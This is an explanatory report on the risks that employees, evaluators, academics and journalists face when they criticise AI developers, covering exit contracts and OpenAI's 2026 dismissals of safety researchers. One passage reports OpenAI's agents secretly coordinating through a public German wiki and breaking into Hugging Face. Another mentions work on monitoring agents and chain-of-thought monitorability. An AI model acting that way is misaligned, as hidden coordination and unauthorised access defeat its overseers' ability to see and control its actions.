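# Career, access and legal risks of publicly criticising AI developers

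## Who criticises AI developers and what it can cost them

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make public claims about how capable and safe their models are. Employees, former employees, outside testers, academics, campaigners and journalists sometimes dispute those claims in public. These critics can lose jobs, money, collaborators or access to the models, and can face legal trouble. They can also become well known. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic in posts accusing the two companies of gambling with people's lives. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). About three weeks later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom say the company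 objected to how they had dealt with outside safety organisations. OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

### Why outside challenge matters

The company that built an AI model holds most of the evidence about it. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how the model scored on internal tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that much of this stays undisclosed. Outsiders cannot rebuild the model to check, because developing a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if the trend continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public,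 so outsiders who test the public version are testing a weaker system than the staff use.

Developers have respectable reasons for some of their secrecy. The same report lists intellectual property, competitive position and the security of the models, but adds that silence about training data can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Developers' motives are harder to establish than how much they withhold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), prepared for the state's governor, cites an index that scores the major developers on what they disclose. In 2024 they averaged 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing what their models do once in use. Those scores are two years old and may have changed.

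The California report argues that outsiders would still be needed if developers disclosed more, because developers can only disclose what they know. Thousands of people are willing to probe a model for faults, far more than any company employs or hires. They come from more places and disciplines than the staff do, and they have no commercial stake in the result. As a caution, the report cites the energy industry, where companies did not fully share their insights into climate impacts with policymakers.

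In May 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) were using a German wiki as a message board to coordinate with one another. Two outside researchers found some 15,000 edits by searching the open web, according to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI already knew about the incident but had told no one outside the company. It acknowledged what had happened only after weeks of silence, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). In the meantime, it had invited two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate a separate break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that OpenAI excluded the wiki from what they could examine. If he is right, the investigators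 could not have found the wiki edits despite their access to internal records, although the edits were publicly visible.

### Five kinds of critic

What a critic stands to lose depends mostly on what he or she needs from the developer.

Current employees have the best evidence about an AI developer, but they also depend on it the most, because it pays their salaries, grants their equity and decides what research they may publish. When the policy researcher Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he said the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published work, Fortune (2024) reported. Two months earlier, his former colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that the communications and lobbying teams had a growing say over what was fit to publish.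 OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment on Kokotajlo's account. Both men had left or were leaving when they spoke, and a colleague who agreed with them but meant to stay had good reason to keep quiet.

Still, in July 2026 more than a thousand people at the top AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slower pace of development. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter that the three dismissed researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni later sent to the company's oversight bodies, gives the number of signatories from OpenAI as 394. Signing a petition about the whole industry is a milder act than accusing one's own employer, and a company would find it hard to dismiss 394 people for it.

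Former employees have given up the salary but often keep other ties to the company. They may still owe it confidentiality, or have signed a non-disparagement clause, which forbids them to criticise it even truthfully. Some still hold vested equity, meaning shares or share-like units they have already earned. In 2024 a group of current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Brundage hoped that leaving would make him more effective, because warnings about AI are "often dismissed as hype when they come from industry".

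Contracted evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or practices under an agreement with it. METR and Redwood Research worked this way on the Hugging Face break-in. Evaluators depend on the developer for the model, the documents needed to interpret the results, and time, and developers limit all three. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes evaluators who get inconsistent access, information they often cannot verify, and days to do work that needs weeks. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood six days after the break-in, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can invite a different evaluator next time, and outsiders would struggle to tell that choice from an ordinary change of supplier. For the same reason, the California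 report calls for public disclosure of whether the developer pays an outside tester and whether it limits what the tester may disclose.

Independent researchers test a developer's models without any contract of that sort. Many are academics who use ordinary customer accounts and must accept the terms of service, the contract that states, among other things, which uses of a model are forbidden. According to the California report, those terms often prohibit safety research, which in effect threatens anyone who does it with suspension or even legal action. How much these researchers depend on the developer varies a good deal with their method. The pair who found the wiki needed no account. Researchers can also, without asking anyone, download and study open-weight models, whose internal parameters the developer has published, but a flaw in an open model is not conclusive evidence about a closed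 one.

Advocacy groups and journalists can often work without a contract or special access to a model. They depend on donors or readers, and on people willing to talk to them. A developer can pressure them mainly through legal action. It can seek a third-party subpoena, which demands documents or testimony from someone who is not a party to the lawsuit, or bring a SLAPP, a suit meant mainly to burden a critic with cost and worry. A news story can also harm people other than the reporter. On 1 September 2026 the technology publication *The Information* ran an article about concerns over how well OpenAI could monitor its newest model. Five weeks later, Korbak and colleagues were still denying that they were its source.

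People move between AI developers, evaluators and government institutes. Mikita Balesni helped found the evaluator Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI. Jasmine Wang came to OpenAI from the British government's AI safety institute, and Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic. Because the field is so small, a critic's next employer or co-author may well be on good terms with the company they criticise. Even an academic with no formal tie to any developer may worry that criticism will hurt a job application.

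### What each of them can lose

The possible costs are of four sorts, and they fall unevenly.

| Kind of critic | Pay and job | Model access | Collaboration and funding | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current employees | Dismissal, lost pay, equity not yet earned | Internal models and data | Joint work with outside groups | Claims over confidential information |
| Former employees | Equity still under company control, later jobs in the industry | Usually gone on leaving | Former colleagues, funders close to the company | Confidentiality and non-disparagement terms |
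| Contracted evaluators | Fees, where the developer pays | The next evaluation, its length and scope | The agreement itself | Breach of the agreement |
| Independent researchers | Later jobs in the industry | Suspended accounts | Grants, research credits, co-authors | Claims over terms of service |
| Advocacy groups and journalists | Little that a developer controls | Seldom essential | Donors, sources inside the company | Subpoenas, lawsuits |

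The developer controls only some of these harms. It can dismiss an employee or close an account, but a funder or co-author can also drop a critic without any word from the company, perhaps only to stay out of the dispute.

Critics may also lose money without anyone penalising them. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon resigned two months before his stock options would have vested. Someone who left on the same day without criticising the company publicly would have faced the same vesting date, so the forfeited options are poor evidence that Anthropic punishes critics, although they are good evidence of how strongly he felt.

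### Chilling effect and retaliation

A chilling effect occurs when people withhold lawful and useful speech because they fear a penalty, whether or not one would follow. Retaliation is penalising someone because they criticised or made a report, rather than for another reason.

Retaliation can occur without staff going quiet, and staff can go quiet without retaliation. The OpenAI dismissals can illustrate both possibilities because the two sides disagree about the facts. Suppose first that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as OpenAI told reporters, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In that case there was no retaliation, but the remaining staff might go quiet anyway, because an employer with a sound reason for a dismissal can still frighten people by keeping the reason to itself. Korbak and colleagues wrote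 that people still at the company had become "afraid to speak", and that everyone has to guess what is allowed if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal.

If the three researchers are right that OpenAI punished them for their safety work, the company retaliated against them but did not silence them. They published a four-page letter on 8 October, about a week after losing their jobs, and each posted a separate account on social media.

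Neither supposition is established. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons, and the claim about frightened colleagues comes from three former employees in a dispute with the company. The claim is plausible, but nobody has published a count of the people who stopped talking.

The definitions also limit what we can conclude from a count of known punishments. A company might have dismissed no critics because it tolerates criticism, or because its staff are too worried to speak up. A clause in the terms of service that the company has never enforced can deter a cautious researcher as much as one it enforces regularly. Frequent public disputes, meanwhile, may be a sign that staff still feel able to disagree openly.

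### Public criticism, reporting and leaking

A chilling effect is the deterrence of lawful speech, so it matters what kind of disclosure someone is making. Public criticism means openly disputing a developer's claims, using opinions or facts the speaker is free to share. Reporting means taking a concern in confidence to someone with authority to act on it, such as a regulator, the police or the company's own board. Leaking means passing on information the speaker has a duty to keep secret, typically to a journalist or another outsider. If fear of dismissal stops an engineer from sending a journalist the details of an unpatched security hole, a reasonable rule is having its intended effect.

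The law protects reporting more than other forms of criticism. Whistleblower laws forbid punishing a worker for specified disclosures to specified recipients, so the California report sets out two tests, one for the topic and one for the channel. Many existing statutes cover only violations of law. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may have broken no law, so an employee who objects may not be protected. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on X that Californian whistleblowers are protected from dismissal when they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not when they go to private groups or the press. Nolan quoted him in her piece on the firings. If Bullock is right, an employee who posts a concern publicly has weaker whistleblower protection than one who sends the same concern to the state's attorney general.

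Employers draw similar lines, at least officially. NPR reported that an OpenAI research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", while the company maintained that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Raising concerns internally can also be risky. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz relays former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's account that the personnel department gave him a formal warning for sharing a memo about security with the board.

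Work with outside safety groups doesn't fit these categories well. Congressman Greg Casar said that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". Bullock, who said he had no firm view on the firings themselves, knew of no law that protects disclosures to such groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Korbak and colleagues instead describe ordinary collaboration. They say Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still being written while it was under way. When rules are that unsettled, an employee can't be sure beforehand whether a conversation will be treated as part of the job or as a leak.

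An outside researcher who finds a way round a model's safeguards can publish it at once, which may help attackers, or warn the developer first and wait. The California report says the field still needs norms for how much notice to give and to whom, since the same flaw often affects models from several companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that developers post explicit permission to test their models, name a channel for reporting flaws and promise not to retaliate against people who use it. Developers could make these commitments by contract, without waiting for legislation.

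## Four views of how far critics are deterred

People who follow AI disagree about how many critics keep quiet for fear of a penalty. Some think a handful of powerful companies can silence a whole field by punishing a few people. Others think attacking a famous company is a good career move. The developers say they enforce ordinary rules and don't punish criticism. A fourth view is that deterrence depends on who is speaking, because a tenured professor and a researcher on a one-year contract face very different risks. Some people hold more than one of these views.

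### Developers' power silences critics

A few companies own the leading models and employ many of the people who understand them. A researcher who falls out with one of those companies can't get the same model elsewhere. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued for protecting outside testers in *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*. They pointed out that researchers also depend on their accounts for other projects, and thought the risk of losing an account might deter people even if nobody threatened to sue.

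Penalties are also cheap for a large company to impose but expensive for a small critic. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had campaigned for SB 53, California's AI transparency law. Encode had three full-time staff, and Calvin wrote in an account reprinted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* that "going against the highest-valued private company in the world is terrifying". Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and now campaigns against its corporate restructuring, called the company's subpoenas "an effective tax on criticism" because lawyers are expensive. Page allowed that OpenAI might only have been fishing for information, but he thought the subpoenas would deter critics either way.

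Legal action may also become cheaper for the developer. The economist Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, wanted OpenAI's legal tactics held to a higher standard because the company would soon have "fleets of long-horizon lawyer agents" that nobody else could use.

The last step in the argument is that uncertainty could let rare penalties deter many people. People who don't know exactly which act brings a penalty have to hold back criticism that would have been safe. Jasmine Wang, one of the three dismissed OpenAI researchers, described what this meant for her former colleagues in a post that NPR quoted: "you could be next, without being told why". Suppose a company dismisses three of its 300 safety researchers without explanation. The other 297 still have their jobs, but each has to estimate the danger from three cases they don't understand.

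All this depends on people having gone quiet, but many have spoken publicly. When Calvin published his account, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised his own employer on social media "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". His post is evidence of fear inside the company, but that fear did not stop him from speaking. The developers also do not act as a bloc. Neel Nanda, who works for Google DeepMind and does not depend on OpenAI for his salary, publicly mocked OpenAI's explanation of the subpoenas.

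### Criticism pays

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the financial version of this argument in a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. He borrowed economists' distinction between two groups that gained from the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers profited from it by selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen counted many professional critics of AI as bootleggers because universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay them. "They are paid to be doomers," he wrote of AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers. He thought the sincere critics also benefited from a sudden flood of media coverage.

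Criticism of a famous developer draws a large audience. Jacob Coxon's resignation posts drew 169 million views within five days, 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026).

Some observers doubt that an audience of that size gathers by itself. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave a fuller version in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He described Coxon as a long-standing believer in AI catastrophe who picked his moment and had the backing of effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement in which worry about AI is common, and of their "well-honed media manipulation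 playbook". Goertzel thought Coxon's fears were heartfelt, but claimed that a critic with an organised network behind him gets more publicity and runs less risk of ending up alone.

Attempts to suppress criticism can also draw attention to it. People often call this the Streisand effect, after the singer whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. Mowshowitz tried to cause this by reprinting links to several campaigns against OpenAI's restructuring and writing that it would be "a real shame" if people shared them a lot. Tyler Johnston, whose watchdog group the Midas Project also received a subpoena, said of OpenAI's demands that "it didn't work". If punishment reliably backfires, a well-advised company will stop trying it, and critics have less to fear than they think.

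This evidence favours successful critics, who are easy to find because they became famous. Nobody keeps a list of people who criticised a developer and got no attention, job or grant. High view counts also don't guarantee an income, and Coxon lost his Anthropic equity by leaving when he did.

Andreessen conceded that a critic who profits from an argument may still be right. He wrote that it is not enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives". He needs the same concession because he invests in technology companies.

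### The rules serve other purposes

Developers explain their rules by purposes that have nothing to do with criticism. They restrict what staff may pass on because they have valuable secrets to protect. They serve millions of people and have to be able to close the accounts of those who misuse the product. When they are in a lawsuit, they look for evidence. Even Longpre and colleagues, who want developers to change their terms of service, accept that the terms are meant to deter malicious users and that they restrict safety research inadvertently.

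OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas. Encode had filed a brief supporting one side in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was involved. He called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation" and said that subpoenas in general "don't assign fault or carry penalties".

Developers also say they punish people for breaking rules, not for their opinions. OpenAI defended the dismissals in those terms and said they followed a thorough investigation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told NPR that each researcher had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo said the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter. That fits poorly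 with the idea that OpenAI fired them for those opinions, although agreeing with a recommendation is easy for a company.

Developers also visibly tolerate some criticism. Kwon said OpenAI's staff were free to disagree with the company about regulation, as they had been during the debate over SB 1047, an earlier California AI bill. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied publicly to Coxon's resignation, saying that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted by paddo). This is real evidence of tolerance, but Anthropic's leaders had been warning about AI for years, so Coxon's view was close to the company's own. A complaint that the leadership flatly rejects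 would be a harder test of that tolerance.

A blunter defence is that some criticism does carry a penalty, but that AI developers are behaving like most employers. One commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes thought it "totally reasonable" to expect employees not to reveal embarrassing internal matters in public without the company's permission. Mowshowitz agreed, although he was otherwise scathing about OpenAI's conduct. On this view, an employee who publicly criticises an AI developer should expect some risk.

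A rule can have a good purpose and still be enforced selectively. Speed limits prevent accidents, but police officers who stop only drivers who have complained about the police are still retaliating. Page made a similar comparison for the subpoenas. Three of the nonprofits he knew to have received one had filed no brief in the Musk case, but all of them, like Encode, had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. Kwon answered that such groups had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that this raised questions about who was funding them.

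Non-disparagement clauses are harder for developers to defend, because neither confidentiality nor preventing misuse can justify banning true criticism that reveals no secrets. Achiam called the dispute over OpenAI's use of them the company's "most significant crisis to date", and credited his colleagues with recognising and correcting the mistake.

### The risk is uneven

Fear and reward could both be real, but for different people. Johnston thought so, saying that OpenAI's demands had failed to stop him but might have worked "if I was just a bit more green, or a bit more easily intimidated".

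How secure critics are depends partly on their position. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in November 2026 before Anthropic's stock market listing, declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Its listed signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze and several emeritus professors. AI developers cannot deny any of them tenure. The advocacy group that announced its own signature in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) called them a "rare coalition of prominent figures".

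However, the list is weaker evidence than it looks. Organisers of a public statement have good reason to display their best-known names first, and this one has a form that anyone can fill in. The list doesn't show who was too frightened to sign. Some signatories also run their own AI companies.

Critics also differ in how much money and permission they have. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, notes that other researchers had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested. Among outside testers, Longpre and colleagues found that only a relatively small group, chosen by the companies, had legal authority to probe models already in public use. The others had to wait for access programmes that often did not respond, or test without permission and risk losing their accounts.

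Legal risk also depends on where a critic lives. Page had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups but lived in London, and he joked that the Hague Convention, a treaty on serving legal papers abroad, had saved him from being subpoenaed too.

If this is right, counting critics can mislead, because the total volume of criticism could be large and growing while one valuable kind disappears. An engineer who ran a failed safety test knows details about it that eminent outsiders do not, since they mostly have to argue from public information. The public would therefore lose more detailed evidence than opinion.

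The pattern has exceptions. Coxon was 27 and had been at Anthropic for four months, and Calvin had joined Encode two years after leaving law school. The claim can therefore only be that young or dependent people face worse odds, and that fewer of them speak out as a result.

### When a self-interested critic would speak

Simple arithmetic makes the disagreement easier to see. Imagine a critic who cares only about his or her own interests. This person speaks if the chance of recognition, multiplied by what recognition is worth, exceeds the expected cost of all the possible penalties. To find that cost, the critic multiplies the chance of each penalty by the harm it would do, and adds up the results:

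chance of recognition × value of recognition > sum of (chance of each penalty × its cost)

The numbers in the table are invented, and each person faces only one possible penalty.

| | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher | 2% chance of 100 = 2 | 10% chance of 50 = 5 | −3 |
| Tenured professor | 10% chance of 100 = 10 | 10% chance of 10 = 1 | +9 |

The junior researcher stays quiet and the professor speaks, although both have the same chance of a penalty, because a penalty would hurt the junior more and people are more likely to notice what the professor says. If the developer doubled the chance of a penalty to 20%, the junior's result would fall to minus 8 and the professor's to plus 8. The professor would break even only if a penalty were certain. A harsher developer therefore mostly discourages people who were already unlikely to speak.

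The critic's decision depends on how likely they believe a penalty is. If the true chance of a penalty for the junior researcher were 1%, the expected loss would be 0.5 and speaking would bring a net gain of 1.5, but a junior researcher who wrongly believed the chance was 10% would still keep quiet. A chilling effect can therefore arise without any retaliation, and clearer rules could undo it without any change in how the company behaves.

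The Streisand effect can be included in the same calculation. If a penalty gave the junior researcher an even chance of becoming known, again valued at 100, the expected gain would rise by 5, from minus 3 to plus 2. Whether the junior researcher speaks could therefore depend on how often penalties backfire for obscure people, as opposed to people who already have an audience.

Critics also act from duty, loyalty and anger, which is why some criticise developers even when this sum is negative. Achiam appealed to duty when he described his role as something like a "public advocate" and said he would be remiss if he kept his thoughts to himself. Loyalty can prompt criticism as well as silence. In the same post, Achiam praised his colleagues at length and presented his criticism as a way of holding the company to its own ideals. People who feel bullied may speak out of anger, to defy the bully,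 even if they expect to lose by it.

The sum also leaves out the benefit to other people. A warning that prevents an accident helps millions of people who will never pay the critic for it, so self-interested people would speak less often than the public would want, even without retaliation.

### Four questions of fact

The disagreement is largely about facts that nobody has measured well, such as how often penalties follow criticism. Known cases are not enough to calculate a rate, which also requires the number of people who criticised developers and suffered nothing. Ten penalties would be a rate of 20% among 50 outspoken critics, but 0.2% among 5,000. Some penalties also never become public, such as when a developer quietly fails to renew a contract.

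To tell whether the criticism caused the penalty, one would have to know how the company treats people who do the same thing but have not criticised it. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had opened an executive's email. Korbak and colleagues say in their letter that she clicked on it by accident and told the executive within minutes. Even a genuine breach can be a pretext if the company usually overlooks it when others do the same. Carelessness is another possible explanation, as the journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. In that case, the company's critics had to pay for lawyers even though nobody set out to punish them.

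A few critics can become famous even if most lose by speaking out. Whether a critic gains depends on what they would have had by staying quiet, which for a researcher at a leading AI company may be a very large salary. A job at an advocacy group is a reward for someone who would otherwise be unemployed, but it could be a steep pay cut for someone leaving Anthropic or OpenAI.

How much criticism people withhold, and why, is the hardest thing to find out, because silence leaves no record and fear is only one reason for it. Calvin told almost nobody about the demand for his private messages until the governor had signed SB 53. He found the episode frightening, but said he waited because he did not want to distract from the bill.

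## Exit contracts, dismissals and the cost to employees

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a contract that barred them from criticising the company or saying they had signed it. Kelsey Piper, a journalist then at Vox, obtained the paperwork and described it in two articles that month.

### How OpenAI's exit agreement worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which they earned gradually and which entitled them to a share of future profits. At most companies, employees who leave keep the equity they have already earned. OpenAI's paperwork, however, gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release giving up legal claims against the company. Anyone who refused could lose units they had already earned.

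The release also contained a non-disparagement clause, under which people who signed promised never to criticise OpenAI. Another term forbade them to reveal that the agreement existed. Breaking either term put their equity at risk again. Piper found that OpenAI had given some leavers only seven days to decide, which left little time to find a lawyer and understand an unusual contract.

OpenAI could also hurt former staff without cancelling their units. The units did not trade on a stock exchange, so holders could sell them only at events that OpenAI arranged, and the documents let OpenAI decide who could take part.

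Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, told Piper he left in April 2024 because he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". He refused to sign the exit agreement, although he had nearly $2 million of equity at stake, which he estimated was about 85% of his family's net worth. Because he hadn't signed, he was free to discuss what the company had asked of him.

Many others were leaving at about the same time. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* reprints a list of safety researchers who had left in the previous six months, and treats the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the company's main safety team, as part of a larger pattern. Outsiders couldn't tell which of these people had signed the exit contract. Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked on policy and legal matters, announced that he was under no such obligation. Former staff who were bound could not honestly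 say the same, and the contract forbade them to disclose that they were bound.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the day after Piper's first article that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said that the provision should not have been in any document and that he had not known about it. Piper's second article reported that his signature was on company papers from April 2023 that created these powers. The signature does not prove that he knew, since chief executives often sign papers they haven't read closely, but it makes it unlikely that a single manager had improvised the arrangement.

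On 23 May 2024, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also released them from their non-disparagement clauses, except where the company had also agreed not to criticise them. People usually need some bargaining power to get a mutual clause like this, so the exception may well have covered senior people who knew a lot. OpenAI did not say how many former staff were still bound.

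### Why an unenforced threat can still deter

Altman's statement that OpenAI never took anyone's equity may well be true, but it is little evidence of whether the clause kept former employees quiet. If every departing employee signed and then kept quiet, the company would have had no reason to take anyone's equity.

Suppose a former employee with $2 million of equity thinks there is a 5% chance of losing it for criticising OpenAI. The expected loss is $100,000, and the only benefit to the employee is the satisfaction of having spoken. Most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of losing nearly everything they own. The 5% is an invented figure, and the true chance may have been close to zero.

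Secrecy made it hard for OpenAI's former staff to judge how likely the company was to carry out its threat. They could not safely discuss it with one another, so they had no way to learn that the company had never done so.

Nobody knows how much criticism the contract suppressed. Former staff have criticised OpenAI since it changed the terms. In early 2026, a researcher resigned after two years there and wrote a New York Times essay explaining her "deep reservations" about advertising in ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The old agreement would have forbidden an essay like that, but she might have written it anyway. Kokotajlo's refusal shows that some people would have given up the money.

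Twelve days after OpenAI released its former staff, thirteen people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Kokotajlo was among them. The letter argued that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It asked the companies to do four things:

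- stop using contracts or vested equity to prevent criticism about risks;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts;
- let staff raise such concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets;
- refrain from punishing staff who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

The last request went well beyond undoing the exit agreement, because it would protect some leakers. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

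Platformer complained that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. They may have had few to offer, but OpenAI had lifted only its ban on criticism, and former staff still owed it confidentiality. They could now call the company careless, but describing the incident that had convinced them might still breach a contract. Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

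### Other developers' contracts

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses, but on different terms. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, wrote that the company had asked at least some staff to sign such clauses and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the forum in July that the company had put standard non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing the terms and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

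McCandlish described the secrecy as a lack of clarity in some agreements. Neel Nanda, who worked at Anthropic before joining Google DeepMind, disagreed, writing that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence and that Anthropic had since released him from it.

Both contracts required silence, but OpenAI's was far more expensive to refuse because the company was threatening to take back equity, which was pay for work its staff had already done. An employee who turns down severance loses only the extra money offered at the end of a job and keeps everything already earned.

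In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, Anthropic promised that any non-disparagement clause it offers will not stop people from raising safety concerns or from revealing that the clause exists. The promise still allows clauses that cover other subjects. OpenAI said in May 2024 that it was removing its non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, and later that year it published its internal policy on raising concerns.

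Much less is public about other companies. No exit contract like OpenAI's seems to have come to light at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, but nobody outside OpenAI knew about its contract until someone refused to sign it.

### The dismissals of autumn 2026

Changing the exit agreement did not help employees who wanted to keep their jobs. Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 had spent the summer working with outside evaluators. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). METR found weaknesses in the version it examined. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected live systems, but METR did not check this claim.

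The two organisations also investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Mikita Balesni took part. Balesni was also trying to persuade several companies to keep their models monitorable. Developers can look for bad intentions by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but some new designs could make that harder. Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang had worked on a 2025 paper about the promise and fragility of this kind of monitoring. The article in *The Information* on 1 September was about the same subject. Korbak and colleagues say they had no reason to leak the story, because it undermined their work on limits that would apply across companies.

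OpenAI dismissed all three at the end of September or on 1 October. Korbak said the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. According to Forlini, OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

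Accounts differ on what the information was. Nolan noted Bloomberg's report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert. The article also says that police had earlier arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. A company that has just had a spying scare might treat any unexplained contact with outsiders more harshly, whatever the employee's views.

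The three published their letter on 8 October, and OpenAI replied the next day, calling the matter a "breach of trust". On 22 October the Wall Street Journal reported, according to EconoTimes' summary, that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, which OpenAI had invited in. Neither the letter nor OpenAI's reply had mentioned this. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not approved Signal, an encrypted messaging app, for such use, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

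Disappearing messages look suspicious to an investigator because they delete themselves after a set time. But they are also an ordinary privacy setting that people who work on security have good reason to use. Once the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether anyone leaked anything.

On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had already led dozens of members of Congress in demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents. Both companies responded, but neither was as open as the members had asked, according to Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

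On 29 October, Casar and nineteen other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they sent 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to dismiss people who shared safety information.

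OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. A letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel one.

Korbak and colleagues had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, but that has not happened. In a November statement titled *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations whose assessors would work inside the company.

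### What the two sides dispute

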